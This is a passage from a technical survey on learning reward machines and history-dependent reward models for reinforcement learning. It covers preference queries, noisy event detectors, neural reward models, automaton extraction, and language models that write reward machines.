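If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, all sixteen are correct 44% of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises this to 98%, for a total of 80 answers. However, labels may be less reliable than comparisons, and the guarantee covers only targets within the class of formulas searched.

Roy and Huang also let the teacher give hints in ordinary language, such as that a delivery should follow a pickup. Correct hints reduced the number of queries by up to 16%. If the learner uses hints only to decide which formulas to test first, a wrong hint slows the search but never rules out the target. A wrong label, however, can eliminate the target permanently.

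Shah and colleagues handle wrong answers by looking for contradictions. If the teacher prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits all three answers. When no automaton fits the answers, a logic solver returns a set of them that can't all be true, and the learner drops that set and continues. In a test on one Tomita language, with a program as the teacher, the learner needed more queries to find the target as the rate of wrong answers rose. The solver doesn't identify which answer in the set is wrong, so the learner may drop correct ones too. The method also misses errors that fit some other automaton, unless a later answer creates a contradiction.

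### Errors that everyone repeats

The majority-vote calculation assumes that the answers are independent. They aren't if the person misunderstands the question. Someone who thinks an uneventful step after a coffee delivery makes no difference will probably give REMAP the same wrong answer all nine times. Asking nine people instead of one won't help if most of them share the misunderstanding.

Even rare misunderstandings matter. If people consistently misjudge one question in a thousand, a run of 1,460 questions has a 23% chance of containing none that they misjudge, and asking each question repeatedly does not raise that chance. A person who is asked the same question again may also remember their earlier answer and repeat it, so nine answers can carry much less information than nine independent ones.

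Sometimes it is better to change how the learner interprets an answer. *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) extends REMAP to comparisons of whole sequences. Its algorithm, Quintic, can interpret "better" as a higher final output, total reward, discounted total or product. If "better" means a higher total, an idle step after a delivery no longer changes the answer.

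The new interpretation makes individual rewards harder to infer. Suppose sequence s followed by event a has a higher total reward than sequence t followed by event b. If the total for s alone was no higher than the total for t, the final a must have earned more than the final b. If s was already ahead, the lead may come entirely from earlier steps, so Quintic checks whether each final event raised or lowered its own sequence's total. When both raised it, or both lowered it, comparing s, t and their two extensions can't determine the order of the two rewards.

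Quintic deals with such cases by guessing which rewards are equal. It prefers guesses that make as many rewards equal as possible, and it backtracks when a guess fails. It learned all 25 target automata under each of the four interpretations. REMAP requires the teacher to give the true value of a counterexample, but Quintic also worked when the teacher said only that the proposed value was wrong. However, it needed at least as many comparisons as REMAP on average and often much more computing time. A program again answered every question, and the algorithm assumes that the answers are perfectly consistent with one of the four interpretations, which the researchers chose in advance.

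PALS, which Fishell and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses its safety rules to revise the preference oracle during learning. Because the rules are a separate source of information, these revisions could correct a systematic error that repeating the questions would not remove. They can't correct mistakes that the rules don't cover, and the tests on Taxi and other games don't show whether they would improve a person's answers.

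### Scoring machines instead of eliminating them

A learner can also treat answers as evidence instead of strict requirements. Suppose a machine contradicts k of n answers, and each answer has an independent error rate ε. The likelihood of the answers is then proportional to

ε^k × (1 − ε)^(n−k)

At a 5% error rate, each additional contradiction makes the answers 19 times less likely. The best machine of a given size is therefore the one that contradicts the fewest answers. Constraint solvers can search for it by treating each answer as a soft constraint, which the machine may violate for a penalty. Rahmani and Fu cite a 2021 method of this kind for learning temporal formulas from noisy data. Quintic also uses a solver that handles soft constraints, but applies them to its guesses about equal rewards. It still treats every answer as binding.

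Soft constraints use answers more efficiently than repeating questions does. Suppose the true machine and a rival predict different answers to nine of the questions already asked. All the other answers affect their scores equally, so the rival scores higher only if at least five of those nine answers are wrong. At a 5% error rate, the probability of this is 0.000033, the same as the probability that a majority vote over nine repetitions of one question is wrong, but no question has to be repeated. A rival that differs on only one question would score higher 5% of the time, so the learner should ask further questions for which the leading candidates predict different answers. With many rivals, the chance that at least one scores higher than the true machine is greater than these figures for a single rival.

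The learner also has to penalise large machines, because extra states can let a machine reproduce errors in the answers. Finding the best machine is hard, since even deciding whether a machine of limited size can fit every answer is NP-hard. A likelihood that assumes independent errors doesn't correct systematic bias. If most people make the same mistake, the highest-scoring machine will reproduce it unless the model of how people answer includes that mistake.

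Fixing the structure in advance makes fitting easier. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025), an expert writes the temporal-logic formula and the algorithm learns only how much weight to give each part. The method captured preferences in a robot navigation task and learned rankings from Formula 1 data, but it requires someone who can write the formula.

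*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) fits a value function, which assigns scores to behaviour, instead of a discrete machine. A person pauses a robot and demonstrates a better continuation, and the learner turns the behaviour before and after the interruption into comparisons. It fits the scores using a likelihood, without assuming that the person's correction is optimal. Correcting the robot takes less effort than ranking abstract lists of events, but the method produces a score rather than a diagram of the task's stages.

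## Neural reward models trained on real human comparisons

Neural networks can also learn rewards that depend on history, and researchers have trained them on human comparisons. These networks take the agent's raw states and actions as input, so nobody has to choose propositions or build an event detector. However, they score each step but don't produce a diagram of the task.

### The Preference Transformer

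Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, relaxed two assumptions in the model that Christiano and colleagues used. They let the reward for a step depend on everything earlier in the clip, and they let some moments count more than others in a person's judgement. The score of a clip becomes a weighted sum:

R = Σ w_t × r_t

Here r_t depends on the states and actions up to step t, and w_t depends on the whole clip. The scores of two clips then enter the Bradley–Terry formula as before.

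The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its first part combines each state and action with the earlier ones. A final layer uses the result to compute r_t, a query vector and a key vector for each step. It then compares each step's query with the keys of all the steps and converts the matches into weights that add up to 1. The average weight that step t receives across all the queries is w_t. Training fits the whole network to people's answers, so nobody has to mark the important moments. In maze clips, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

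The tasks used recordings of simulated robots. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a medium or large maze. In other tasks, a one-legged or two-legged robot has to run, or a robot arm has to lift a cube or move a can. Kim and colleagues answered the comparisons themselves, following written rules. For example, a robot that has fallen over should lose to one that has not, even if it is closer to the goal. They compared 100 pairs of three-second clips for a medium maze, 1,000 for a large one, and 100 or 500 for each of the other datasets. The 1,000 comparisons took one to two hours, or about 4 to 7 seconds each.

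They then trained agents on each learned reward. The table gives average scores, where 100 means expert performance in the mazes and running tasks, and a 100% success rate for the arm.

| Tasks | Memoryless network | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Running | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

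The transformer's advantage was large in the mazes and small for the arm. However, these tasks do not need memory as the coffee task does. The maze reward, for instance, depends only on whether the robot is near the goal. A better test of memory is the double backflip, which Kim and colleagues taught to the one-legged robot with 300 comparisons. The reward has to depend on how many rotations the robot has completed, and an agent with a memoryless reward failed to learn it. A reward machine could represent the same task with one state per completed rotation, if someone supplied a rotation detector.

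The transformer's memory is also short, because the reward model receives only the last 100 steps while the agent trains. If the agent had picked up coffee 150 steps earlier and its current state did not show this, the model could not reward the delivery correctly. A reward machine would stay in u1 for as long as necessary.

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments but replaced the people with a program that answered according to the benchmark's reward. On the running tasks, the recurrent network then scored 85.6 and the transformer 80.1, whereas the transformer had scored higher with human answers. Results from simulated teachers, including those for the automaton learners, may therefore not hold when people answer instead.

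### A recurrent memory that can be plotted

The recurrent network in that comparison came from Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. Their model has a hidden state h, which it updates at every step:

h_(t+1) = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t), with reward R(s_t, a_t, h_(t+1))

A reward machine has the same form, except that u takes one of a few values and changes in response to propositions. In the neural model, h is a list of real numbers, and the network learns δ from raw states and actions. Early and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the old hidden state carries over.

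A program labelled each trajectory with its exact total reward, which carries more information than a comparison. The model trained on 5,000 of these labels for each of four navigation tasks. In the Key task, the agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already visited a key zone, but it observes only its position.

Early and colleagues limited the hidden state to two numbers so they could plot it. In the Key task, the points from before and after the agent collected the key formed separate groups, much like two machine states. The groups also split according to the agent's horizontal position, a distinction the task does not need. They then moved the agent along hand-written routes and followed the hidden state across the plot to check that it changed at the right moments.

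These checks relied on knowing the task's structure, since the researchers coloured the points by the true stage of the task and chose two dimensions knowing that two would be enough. Someone with only human answers would have to work out what each group of points meant. Training was also unreliable on the hardest task, in which a spacecraft must land, wait 50 steps and take off again. Some runs got stuck at poor solutions, and the reported results cover the best five of ten runs.

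Unlike REMAP, the model tolerated wrong labels well. In the navigation tasks, Early and colleagues had to swap at least 30% of the labels before it performed as badly as a memoryless network trained on correct labels, except on one measure in one task.

### Newer reward models

*DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested transformer reward models on running tasks, using 2,000 comparisons from crowd workers. The transformer did better than a memoryless network under two of three methods for training the agent, and slightly worse under the third (71.5 against 72.7).

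Pang and colleagues' own reward model uses diffusion, in which a network learns to remove artificial noise from data. The model scores each step separately and has no memory. Its best version averaged 79.3 under the third method, and with only 50 comparisons it averaged 81.3. A memoryless reward can therefore beat the transformer on tasks that don't require memory. They did not test the mazes, where the transformer's advantage had been largest.

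In robotics, much recent work aims to build general-purpose reward models that judge video against a written instruction. *Dream2Reward* (2026) lists five of them. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one of the five, described in *Robometer*, on over a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people. They built comparisons automatically by pairing successes with failures, pairing recordings of different tasks, and playing parts of successful videos backwards. A new task therefore requires no new human comparisons, though people produced many of the recordings.

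With rewards from this model, a real robot arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% on a one-stage task and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task, measured over 20 trials. For the two-stage task, a separate vision-language model split the instruction into stages, and the robot moved to the next stage when the reward model predicted success. This amounts to a simple reward machine, a chain of stages with a neural network as its event detector.

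Researchers still collect human comparisons for individual tasks. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare clips and record reasons for their choices, and the network learns to predict both the preferences and the reasons. Some papers, such as *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026), still use recurrent models. For agents that work in text, language models can judge behaviour against written rubrics.

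### Do automata need fewer human answers?

| Study | Answers per task | Who answered | Input | What the learner recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiung and colleagues | about 1,460 comparisons for a 1,000-sequence table, plus equivalence queries | a program | sets of propositions | exact machine |
| Shah and colleagues | 219 comparisons and 24 labels on average, for six states | a program | two letters | automaton |
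| Rahmani and Fu | about 10,000 comparisons | a program | three letters | correct machine in most samples |
| Kim and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 comparisons | the researchers | raw states and actions | score for each step |
| Early and colleagues | 5,000 exact totals (navigation) | a program | positions and actions | score and hidden state |
| Pang and colleagues | 50 to 2,000 comparisons | crowd workers | raw states and actions | score for each step |
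| Liang and colleagues | none for a new task | nobody (pairs built from recordings) | video and an instruction | progress score |

None of these studies fits both an automaton and a neural network to the same human answers, so the claim that automata need fewer human answers is untested. Comparing the counts in the table would not test it, because the learners received different inputs and recovered different things.

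Two other studies come close. Parac and colleagues compare a reward-machine learner with a recurrent network, but without human answers. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compares neural networks with decision trees, which are readable hierarchies of if–then rules, on simulated aircraft-handling tasks. Both kinds of model learned from preference labels, and trees with about 20 outcomes were broadly competitive. This shows that a readable reward can perform well, but these trees score each step separately and have no memory of earlier stages.

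In theory, automata should need few answers. The coffee task's machine has four states, two possible outputs and eight input letters (for three propositions). This allows 4^32 sets of transitions and 2^4 assignments of outputs, or about 2^65 machines if we ignore differences in state names. An answer of "better", "worse" or "equal" carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so identifying an arbitrary machine of this size takes at least about 41 answers. With all eight OfficeWorld propositions, the minimum rises to about 1,300.

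The small number thus depends on someone having already chosen the three relevant propositions, which a neural network would have to learn from the answers or from other data. A fair test would also count the work of choosing them. Researchers could run such a test on the double backflip by fitting both kinds of learner to the same 300 comparisons, with and without a rotation detector.

### When a network tracks the right state

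A network that earns high reward might still not track the stages of the task. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this with a hidden automaton. At each step, either the agent or chance picks a symbol, with equal probability, and the symbol moves the automaton to its next state. The agent observes the symbols but never the state, and earns a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state. Allchin then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the true state from the network's internal activity.

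When Allchin trained a recurrent network directly on the true states, it predicted them perfectly, so it had enough capacity. Training on reward alone often failed, especially on permutation automata, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state. One example is parity, where the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A single random symbol later on makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward contains no information about an early choice unless the agent's later choices already depend on the state.

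On 153 new automata, the probe failed to recover the state adequately for 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others. Reward was low in most of these cases. Agents earned at least 85% of the best possible reward on 28 automata, and the network tracked the state on 26 of those. In this sample, high reward was therefore a fairly good but not conclusive sign that the network tracked the state.

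Many reward machines fall outside the permutation class. In the coffee task, "coffee" leads to u1 from both u0 and u1, so different histories end in the same state. Allchin extracted automata from seven real process logs, including records of loan applications and hospital billing. None was a permutation automaton, and the agents learned all seven. A task that depends on whether someone has pressed a switch an odd or even number of times would be harder to learn.

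The right state may be easier to learn for a reward model than for Allchin's networks, which learned to choose actions, because a reward model only has to score existing trajectories. In a small test by Early and colleagues, each press of a switch reversed a hidden setting, as in parity. Their LSTM learned the rewards well from their exact totals, while a memoryless network failed, but this does not show that comparisons would be enough.

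### Extracting an automaton from a network

A neural memory does not require anyone to choose propositions, but it has no readable stages and no guarantee outside its training data. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) recover a readable machine in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* by using a trained network as the teacher for L*. They answer each membership query by running the sequence through the network.

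Equivalence queries are harder because the network's hidden state can take infinitely many values. The algorithm divides these values into regions and treats each region as one state of a rough automaton. It then looks for a sequence on which the rough automaton and the one L* proposes give different outputs, and runs that sequence through the network. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* receives the sequence as a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the algorithm splits a region and continues.

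Extraction worked well on networks that had learned simple languages. Weiss and colleagues recovered each of the seven Tomita languages in under two seconds. On randomly generated languages, extraction recovered the exact target in 36 of 54 experiments.

The method could greatly reduce the human work in learning a reward machine, because people would answer a few hundred comparisons to train a network that could then answer thousands of queries. Training the network would also average out some human mistakes before L* began. But Weiss and colleagues trained their networks on labelled strings, so they did not test this use. A reward model produces continuous scores, which someone would have to group into a small set of outputs. L* also needs a finite alphabet, so a robot's raw observations would again require propositions and detectors.

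The extracted machine also describes the network's rewards, which may differ from what people wanted. L* queries the network on many sequences unlike those in the training data, where its outputs may be least reliable. Even when the algorithm finishes, the machine is not guaranteed to match the network on every sequence.

One network in the study had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The extraction algorithm soon found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. L* later proposed a machine with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training examples was close to random, and extraction ran out of time without producing a usable machine. It still exposed errors in the network that the test set had missed.

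## The Prob-IRM method and imperfect event detectors

REMAP and the other automaton learners described so far assume that the event detector never makes a mistake. Parac and colleagues drop this assumption in Prob-IRM (Probabilistic Induction of Reward Machines), which learns a reward machine even when its detectors make errors. A person still has to choose the propositions. The method learns from whether the agent succeeds or fails at its task and uses no human comparisons.

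### From sensor readings to a reward machine

Prob-IRM starts by turning sensor readings into probabilities. Each proposition has its own sensor, with a known chance of firing when the event occurs and of staying silent when it does not. Parac and colleagues give the example of an OfficeWorld map with two coffee machines among 108 cells and a sensor that is right 99% of the time in both cases. If the sensor fires, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent really is at a coffee machine:

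(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

The result is well below 99% because the agent is usually somewhere else, so there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a correct detection. If the sensor detects nothing, the probability is about 0.0002.

An episode therefore produces a list of probabilities, but the learning system needs definite events. Prob-IRM draws ten possible label sequences from each episode, including each event at each step with its given probability. It then removes empty steps and immediate repeats. If the coffee reading has a probability of 65% and the office reading is nearly certain, six or seven of the ten draws will typically be "coffee, office" and the rest just "office". Each distinct sequence becomes an example marked with the episode's outcome (success, failure or unfinished). Sequences drawn more often get more weight, and the method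 adjusts the weights so that common outcomes don't dominate rare ones.

ILASP, a logic-programming system, then searches for rules that define a machine. A candidate's score is the length of its rules plus the total weight of the examples it gets wrong, and ILASP chooses the one with the lowest score. It can therefore ignore a rare sequence that probably came from a sensor error if explaining it would take too many extra rules.

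The agent can't be sure which machine state it is in, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state. In the example, the belief starts almost entirely on u0. After the coffee sensor fires, it is 35% on u0 and 65% on u1. The policy takes the agent's position and this belief as input. At each step, the agent's reward is the increase in its belief that the task is complete, minus the increase in its belief that it has failed, plus a bonus for moving closer to completion in the machine.

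When an episode ends, Prob-IRM compares the final belief with the actual outcome, which is assumed to be known for certain. The error is −log p, where p is the probability that the belief gave to that outcome. If the average error exceeds 0.6 (the error of a machine that always gives the true outcome a probability of 55%), ILASP learns a new machine, which replaces the old one only if it scores better. ILASP also receives examples generated from the old machine, because a trained agent keeps to a few good routes and its recent episodes may no longer show the others.

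### How detector errors accumulate

Suppose the coffee and office sensors each fire falsely on 1% of steps, and an agent wanders around without reaching either place. A reward machine that trusts every detection moves to u1 at the first false coffee reading and to uA at the next false office reading. The chance of at least one false coffee reading in n steps is 1 − 0.99^n. Ignoring cases where both sensors misfire in the same step, the chance of a false delivery is

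1 − 0.99^n − n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1)

| Steps | Chance of a false coffee reading | Chance of a false delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 500 | 99% | 96% |

Parac and colleagues let episodes of the coffee task run for up to 500 steps. With sensors that are right 99% of the time, the reward machine would record a delivery in almost every full-length episode in which the agent only wandered.

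Keeping a belief reduces the damage from a false coffee reading, which moves only 65% of the belief to u1. But a second false reading raises that share to 88%, and a third raises it to 96%. Each step without a coffee reading also moves about 0.02% of the remaining belief to u1, which adds up to 9% over 500 steps.

### Results in OfficeWorld and WaterWorld

Parac and colleagues tested three tasks in OfficeWorld: delivering coffee, delivering coffee and mail, and visiting A, B, C and D in order. They used five sets of ten random maps. They also tested three tasks in WaterWorld, a continuous environment in which the agent floats among twelve moving balls and has to touch certain colours in a given order. They ran each WaterWorld task with five random seeds.

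The Prob-IRM experiments tested sensor confidences of 100%, 90% and 80%, where confidence is the probability that an event really happened when its sensor fires. The lower levels are less noisy than they may seem, because for an event as rare as coffee in the example above, a sensor must be right on about 99.5% of steps to reach 80% confidence. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first event in the task was noisy, except when the agent could collect coffee and mail in either order, in which case both of those sensors were noisy.

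The comparison included an agent that had a correct handcrafted machine and also kept a belief over machine states. A second agent used recurrent proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with an LSTM added for memory, and had no reward machine. A third used ISA, an earlier machine learner that treats every detection as correct.

| Task | Prob-IRM | Recurrent PPO | ISA |
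|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | matches the handcrafted machine at every noise level, but takes longer | never succeeds consistently | good without noise, much worse with it |
| Coffee and mail | comparable to the handcrafted machine at every level | fails | good without noise, even worse with it than on coffee |
| A, B, C, D | succeeds at 100% and 90%, declines at 80% | fails at every level | good without noise, fails with it |
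| Red, green, blue | close to the handcrafted machine | learns much more slowly | good without noise, much worse with it |
| Red then green, blue at any time | matches the handcrafted machine in reward and speed | slower, but succeeds | worse with noise |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | succeeds at every level | makes no progress | times out even without noise |

The decline on the A, B, C, D task came from one particularly difficult seed. PPO's failures show the value of an explicit reward machine for these tasks, although the LSTM had only 32 units, the largest size that Parac and colleagues tried.

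Prob-IRM did better than the handcrafted machine in a harder version of the coffee task, where the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy. An episode stops once the agent's belief that it has reached a final state hits 50%. False readings gradually raised this belief, but more slowly with the learned machine than with the handcrafted one, so fewer episodes stopped early. A machine that describes the task correctly is therefore not always the best one to use with noisy sensors.

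Parac and colleagues also replaced the artificial sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' average F1 scores were 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. The F1 score combines missed and false detections, and a perfect detector scores 1. With these classifiers, neither the learned nor the handcrafted machine led to optimal behaviour, though the learned one did only slightly worse than the handcrafted one.

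Task length was a clearer limit. At 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three places in order. Performance started to fall at four places and dropped sharply at five, because the chance of recording a successful episode without errors shrinks exponentially with the number of events. If each required event has an 80% chance of appearing correctly, a three-event sequence appears correctly 51% of the time and a five-event sequence 33%, not counting false detections.

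Noise also slows the search for a machine. On the A, B, C, D task, ILASP took an average of 0.2% of the training time with perfect sensors and 27% at 80% confidence, with a maximum of 75%. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) had tested an earlier version of the method in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*. When all the sensors were noisy and confidence was 50%, its runs did not finish within 24 hours, even on the coffee task. For an event as rare as coffee in the example, 50% confidence corresponds to a sensor that is right on 98% of steps, so a detector can be right on almost every step and still be too noisy for the method.

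### Limitations of the method

Parac and colleagues list several ways Prob-IRM can go wrong. One is that the belief update treats every reading as new evidence, even when the agent stands still. If the agent stays in one cell and receives the same 65% coffee reading three times, its belief in u1 climbs to 96% although it has learned nothing new. They saw little practical effect from this in their experiments.

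The reward machine can also omit a necessary step. If a building's layout forces the agent to pass the coffee machine before it can reach the office, "office" alone explains every successful episode, and the shortest reward machine leaves out the coffee. In a building with a second entrance that bypasses the coffee machine, it would wrongly reward the agent for reaching the office without coffee.

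The preference for short machines can also prevent learning from converging. Parac and colleagues construct a task in which the agent succeeds by reaching either A or B. The examples have a total weight of 10, and an extra edge in the machine adds a penalty of 6. When the two routes are equally common, ignoring one adds a penalty of only 5, so ILASP keeps a machine that accepts only A or only B. As the balance of examples shifts, it can switch between the two indefinitely. Each switch needs more new episodes than the last, and the hundredth would take about 500 million, so the switching is unlikely to matter much in practice. The bias toward short machines could matter more, because ILASP may treat a rare but valid way of doing the task as noise and discard it.

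### Using the method with comparisons

Prob-IRM uses stronger evidence than a preference comparison, because its data include whether each episode succeeded. Much of the method could still work with preferences. The belief update works with any reward machine, including one REMAP has learned. The weighted examples could become weighted comparisons, which a solver can treat as soft constraints. The test for when to relearn the machine would have to change, perhaps to how well the current machine predicts people's answers. Parac and colleagues did not test any of this.

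If people compared videos, detector errors would look like human errors to the learner. Suppose someone prefers a video in which the agent brings coffee to the office over one in which it arrives without coffee. If the detector misses the coffee in the first video, both label sequences contain only "office", and no reward machine can match the person's correct answer. If such misses are occasional, the other answers can outweigh this one. REMAP avoids the problem during learning because its teacher compares written label sequences instead of videos, but the agent still needs a detector when it uses the learned machine.

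### When a proposition is missing

A missing proposition has the same effect as a detector that always misses the event. In the two deliveries below, the agent meets a colleague in the corridor. None of OfficeWorld's eight propositions describes a collision or a spill.

| Step | First delivery | Second delivery | Propositions in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | starts in the corridor | starts in the corridor | none |
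| 1 | reaches the coffee machine | reaches the coffee machine | coffee |
| 2 | waits for the colleague to pass | walks into the colleague | none |
| 3 | walks on | walks on, having spilled half the coffee | none |
| 4 | reaches the office | reaches the office | office |

Almost anyone would prefer the first delivery, but any reward machine gives both the same score because it starts in the same state and reads the same five sets of propositions. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that people will choose each delivery half the time, and the best-fitting machine still predicts 50% even if a thousand people all choose the first. Adding machine states or improving the search cannot change this. In general, Parac and colleagues require the detector's label sequence to preserve enough information to determine the reward.

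More comparisons can make the learned reward worse. If waiting for the colleague usually takes a few extra steps, a learner that keeps empty steps could explain people's answers with a machine that rewards slow deliveries. More such answers would strengthen the evidence for this wrong rule.

Comparisons of videos can at least reveal that a proposition is missing, because people will consistently prefer one of two trajectories with identical label sequences. REMAP's questions can't reveal this, because its teacher would see two identical lists. Someone still has to notice the gap, add the proposition and build a detector for it. Adding many propositions in advance quickly becomes burdensome. The alternative is to learn the propositions from raw observations.

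### Finding propositions in an expert's behaviour

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) learns both the machine and the event detector without observing any propositions or rewards. It uses the behaviour of an expert who acts optimally for the hidden reward, apart from some deliberate randomness. If the expert behaves differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. In the coffee task, an expert in the corridor heads for the coffee machine at first and for the office later. A logic solver looks for a machine and an assignment of one proposition to each cell that together satisfy all such constraints.

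The method requires a lot of information: a model of how the environment responds to actions, an upper limit u_max on the number of machine states, and the expert's probability of taking each action after every possible history up to a certain length. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories longer than |S| × u_max² add no new constraints, where |S| is the number of environment states. This is because, when the true machine and a candidate run side by side, there are at most |S| × u_max² combinations of environment state and the two machine states. Any longer history must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop between the repeats leaves the endpoint unchanged.

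The test environment was a 4×4 grid in which the robot occasionally slips into a neighbouring cell. In one task, the robot had to patrol four rooms in order. A length of 256 steps is sufficient for 16 cells and four machine states, but nine steps were enough in practice. The solver found 36 solutions, all identical to the true machine and room layout except for the names of the states and propositions. In the other task, the robot had to carry items between two cells while avoiding a danger zone, and nine steps were again enough.

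Even on this small grid, the patrol task produced 414 million pairs of histories that had to lead to different machine states, which took about 25 GB to store. A more selective version queries only pairs on which the remaining candidates disagree. This reduced the storage to 0.15 GB and the running time from about two hours to one. With the larger of two sample sizes, the selective version found the right set of solutions in 96.6% of 30 trials. Shehab and colleagues call the work a foundational step. It assumes a finite set of environment states and exact knowledge of the expert's probabilities, and the learned propositions are unnamed groups of cells that a person would still have to interpret.

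Behaviour can also leave out information that a comparison would supply. In an earlier study, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the learner was given the propositions, and a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. Success earned a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through the forbidden arrangement earned 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases the robot's later actions did not affect its reward, so the expert acted at random. The learner therefore could not tell the two histories apart, and more than 1,000 machines with up to four states fitted the data. One comparison between a good history and a bad one would have ruled out every machine that rewards them equally.

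### Learning detectors from observations

A neural network can also learn to detect events. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) supply the reward machine and train a network to recognise its symbols from the rewards the agent receives. The network did not learn well from very sparse rewards, so Umili et al. added intermediate rewards based on the distance to the end of the machine. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses the same technique to train a detector for agents that follow instructions in temporal logic.

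*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) learns the machine as well. A neural network converts each observation into probabilities for a fixed number of symbols. A table of adjustable probabilities then updates a belief over machine states, much as in Prob-IRM, and a second table converts the belief into a predicted reward. Because every part can change gradually, ordinary neural network training can fit all of them to the observed rewards at once. A temperature setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the result resembles an ordinary finite-state machine.

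They tested this on grid tasks in which the agent had to visit some items, sometimes in order, and avoid others. The agent observed either its coordinates or a 64×64 image. Over five runs per task, their method generally earned more reward than recurrent networks, especially when there were items to avoid, since each mistake brought an immediate penalty. Allowing 30 machine states instead of five made little difference. However, they gave the model the correct number of symbols (five), which a user would not normally know.

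A model of this kind could in principle learn from comparisons, because its predicted rewards can go into the Bradley–Terry formula. But one answer about a whole clip gives much less information than a reward at every step, and sparse rewards already made the detectors hard to train. People would also have to interpret the learned symbols before they could read the machine. Krug and Neider use readable formulas instead of learned symbols, and their results match those of existing reward machine methods.

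*Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) infers both the machine and its propositions from videos of a scripted expert moving blocks with a simulated robot arm. An existing image network converts each frame into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm finds arrangements that appear often, assuming that demonstrations spend more time at subgoals. Each cluster becomes a machine state with its own proposition, which is true when the current frame is close enough to a typical image from that cluster. A person can look at these images to see what each state means.

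The method recovered the correct machine for all five tasks, using one to six demonstrations per task. Placing three blocks required six, to cover every order. Baert and colleagues compared the inferred machine with a handwritten one that had access to the blocks' exact positions. Agents using the two machines placed blocks with similar accuracy. Agents using the handwritten machine earned more reward when stacking three blocks, but those using the inferred one had lower placement errors when placing three, because two of the ten runs with the handwritten machine failed.

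Detector errors still caused problems. Sometimes the arm placed a block correctly but the image did not match closely enough, so the machine stayed in the same state until the episode ended. Baert and colleagues also tuned the matching threshold and two clustering settings separately for each task. This tuning takes human effort that a count of demonstrations does not include.

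## The ARM-FM system, in which a language model writes the machine

The methods described so far infer a reward machine from answers, recordings or demonstrations. A language model can instead write one from a description of the task. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to train agents in a 3D world and on simulated robot-arm tasks, which are much more complex than REMAP's gridworlds. The language model also writes the event detectors, and the system uses no human comparisons.

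### From a description to a trained agent

The user supplies a text description of the task and an image of the environment. A language model called the generator writes a reward machine in a fixed text format. A second model, the critic, checks it for missing cases, unreachable states, steps in the wrong order and rewards that an agent could exploit. The generator revises its draft, and the two repeat this for several rounds. In any round, a person can take the critic's place and type a comment. The models write and check the event detectors in the same way, with one short Python function for each event. The generator also writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key".

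In the gridworlds, the function for "has a key" reads the simulator's record of what the agent is carrying. Functions like this avoid most of the noise that Prob-IRM has to handle, but they work only if the simulator makes such records available.

Another network turns each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The policy receives the current instruction's embedding along with its observation, so it can reuse what it learned about picking up a red key when a new task requires a blue one. During training, the agent receives the reward machine's rewards for each stage plus the environment's own reward, which usually comes only at the end of the task.

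### A machine for two locked doors

In a gridworld task called UnlockToUnlock, the agent needs a yellow key to open a yellow door. Behind it is a red key, which opens a red door to the final room. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, produced this machine:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | picks up the yellow key | u1 | 0.1 |
| u1 | opens the yellow door | u2 | 0.2 |
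| u1 | loses the yellow key | u0 | −0.1 |
| u2 | picks up the red key | u3 | 0.1 |
| u3 | opens the red door | u4 | 0.2 |
| u3 | loses the red key | u2 | −0.1 |
| u4 | enters the final room | u5 (end) | 0.3 |
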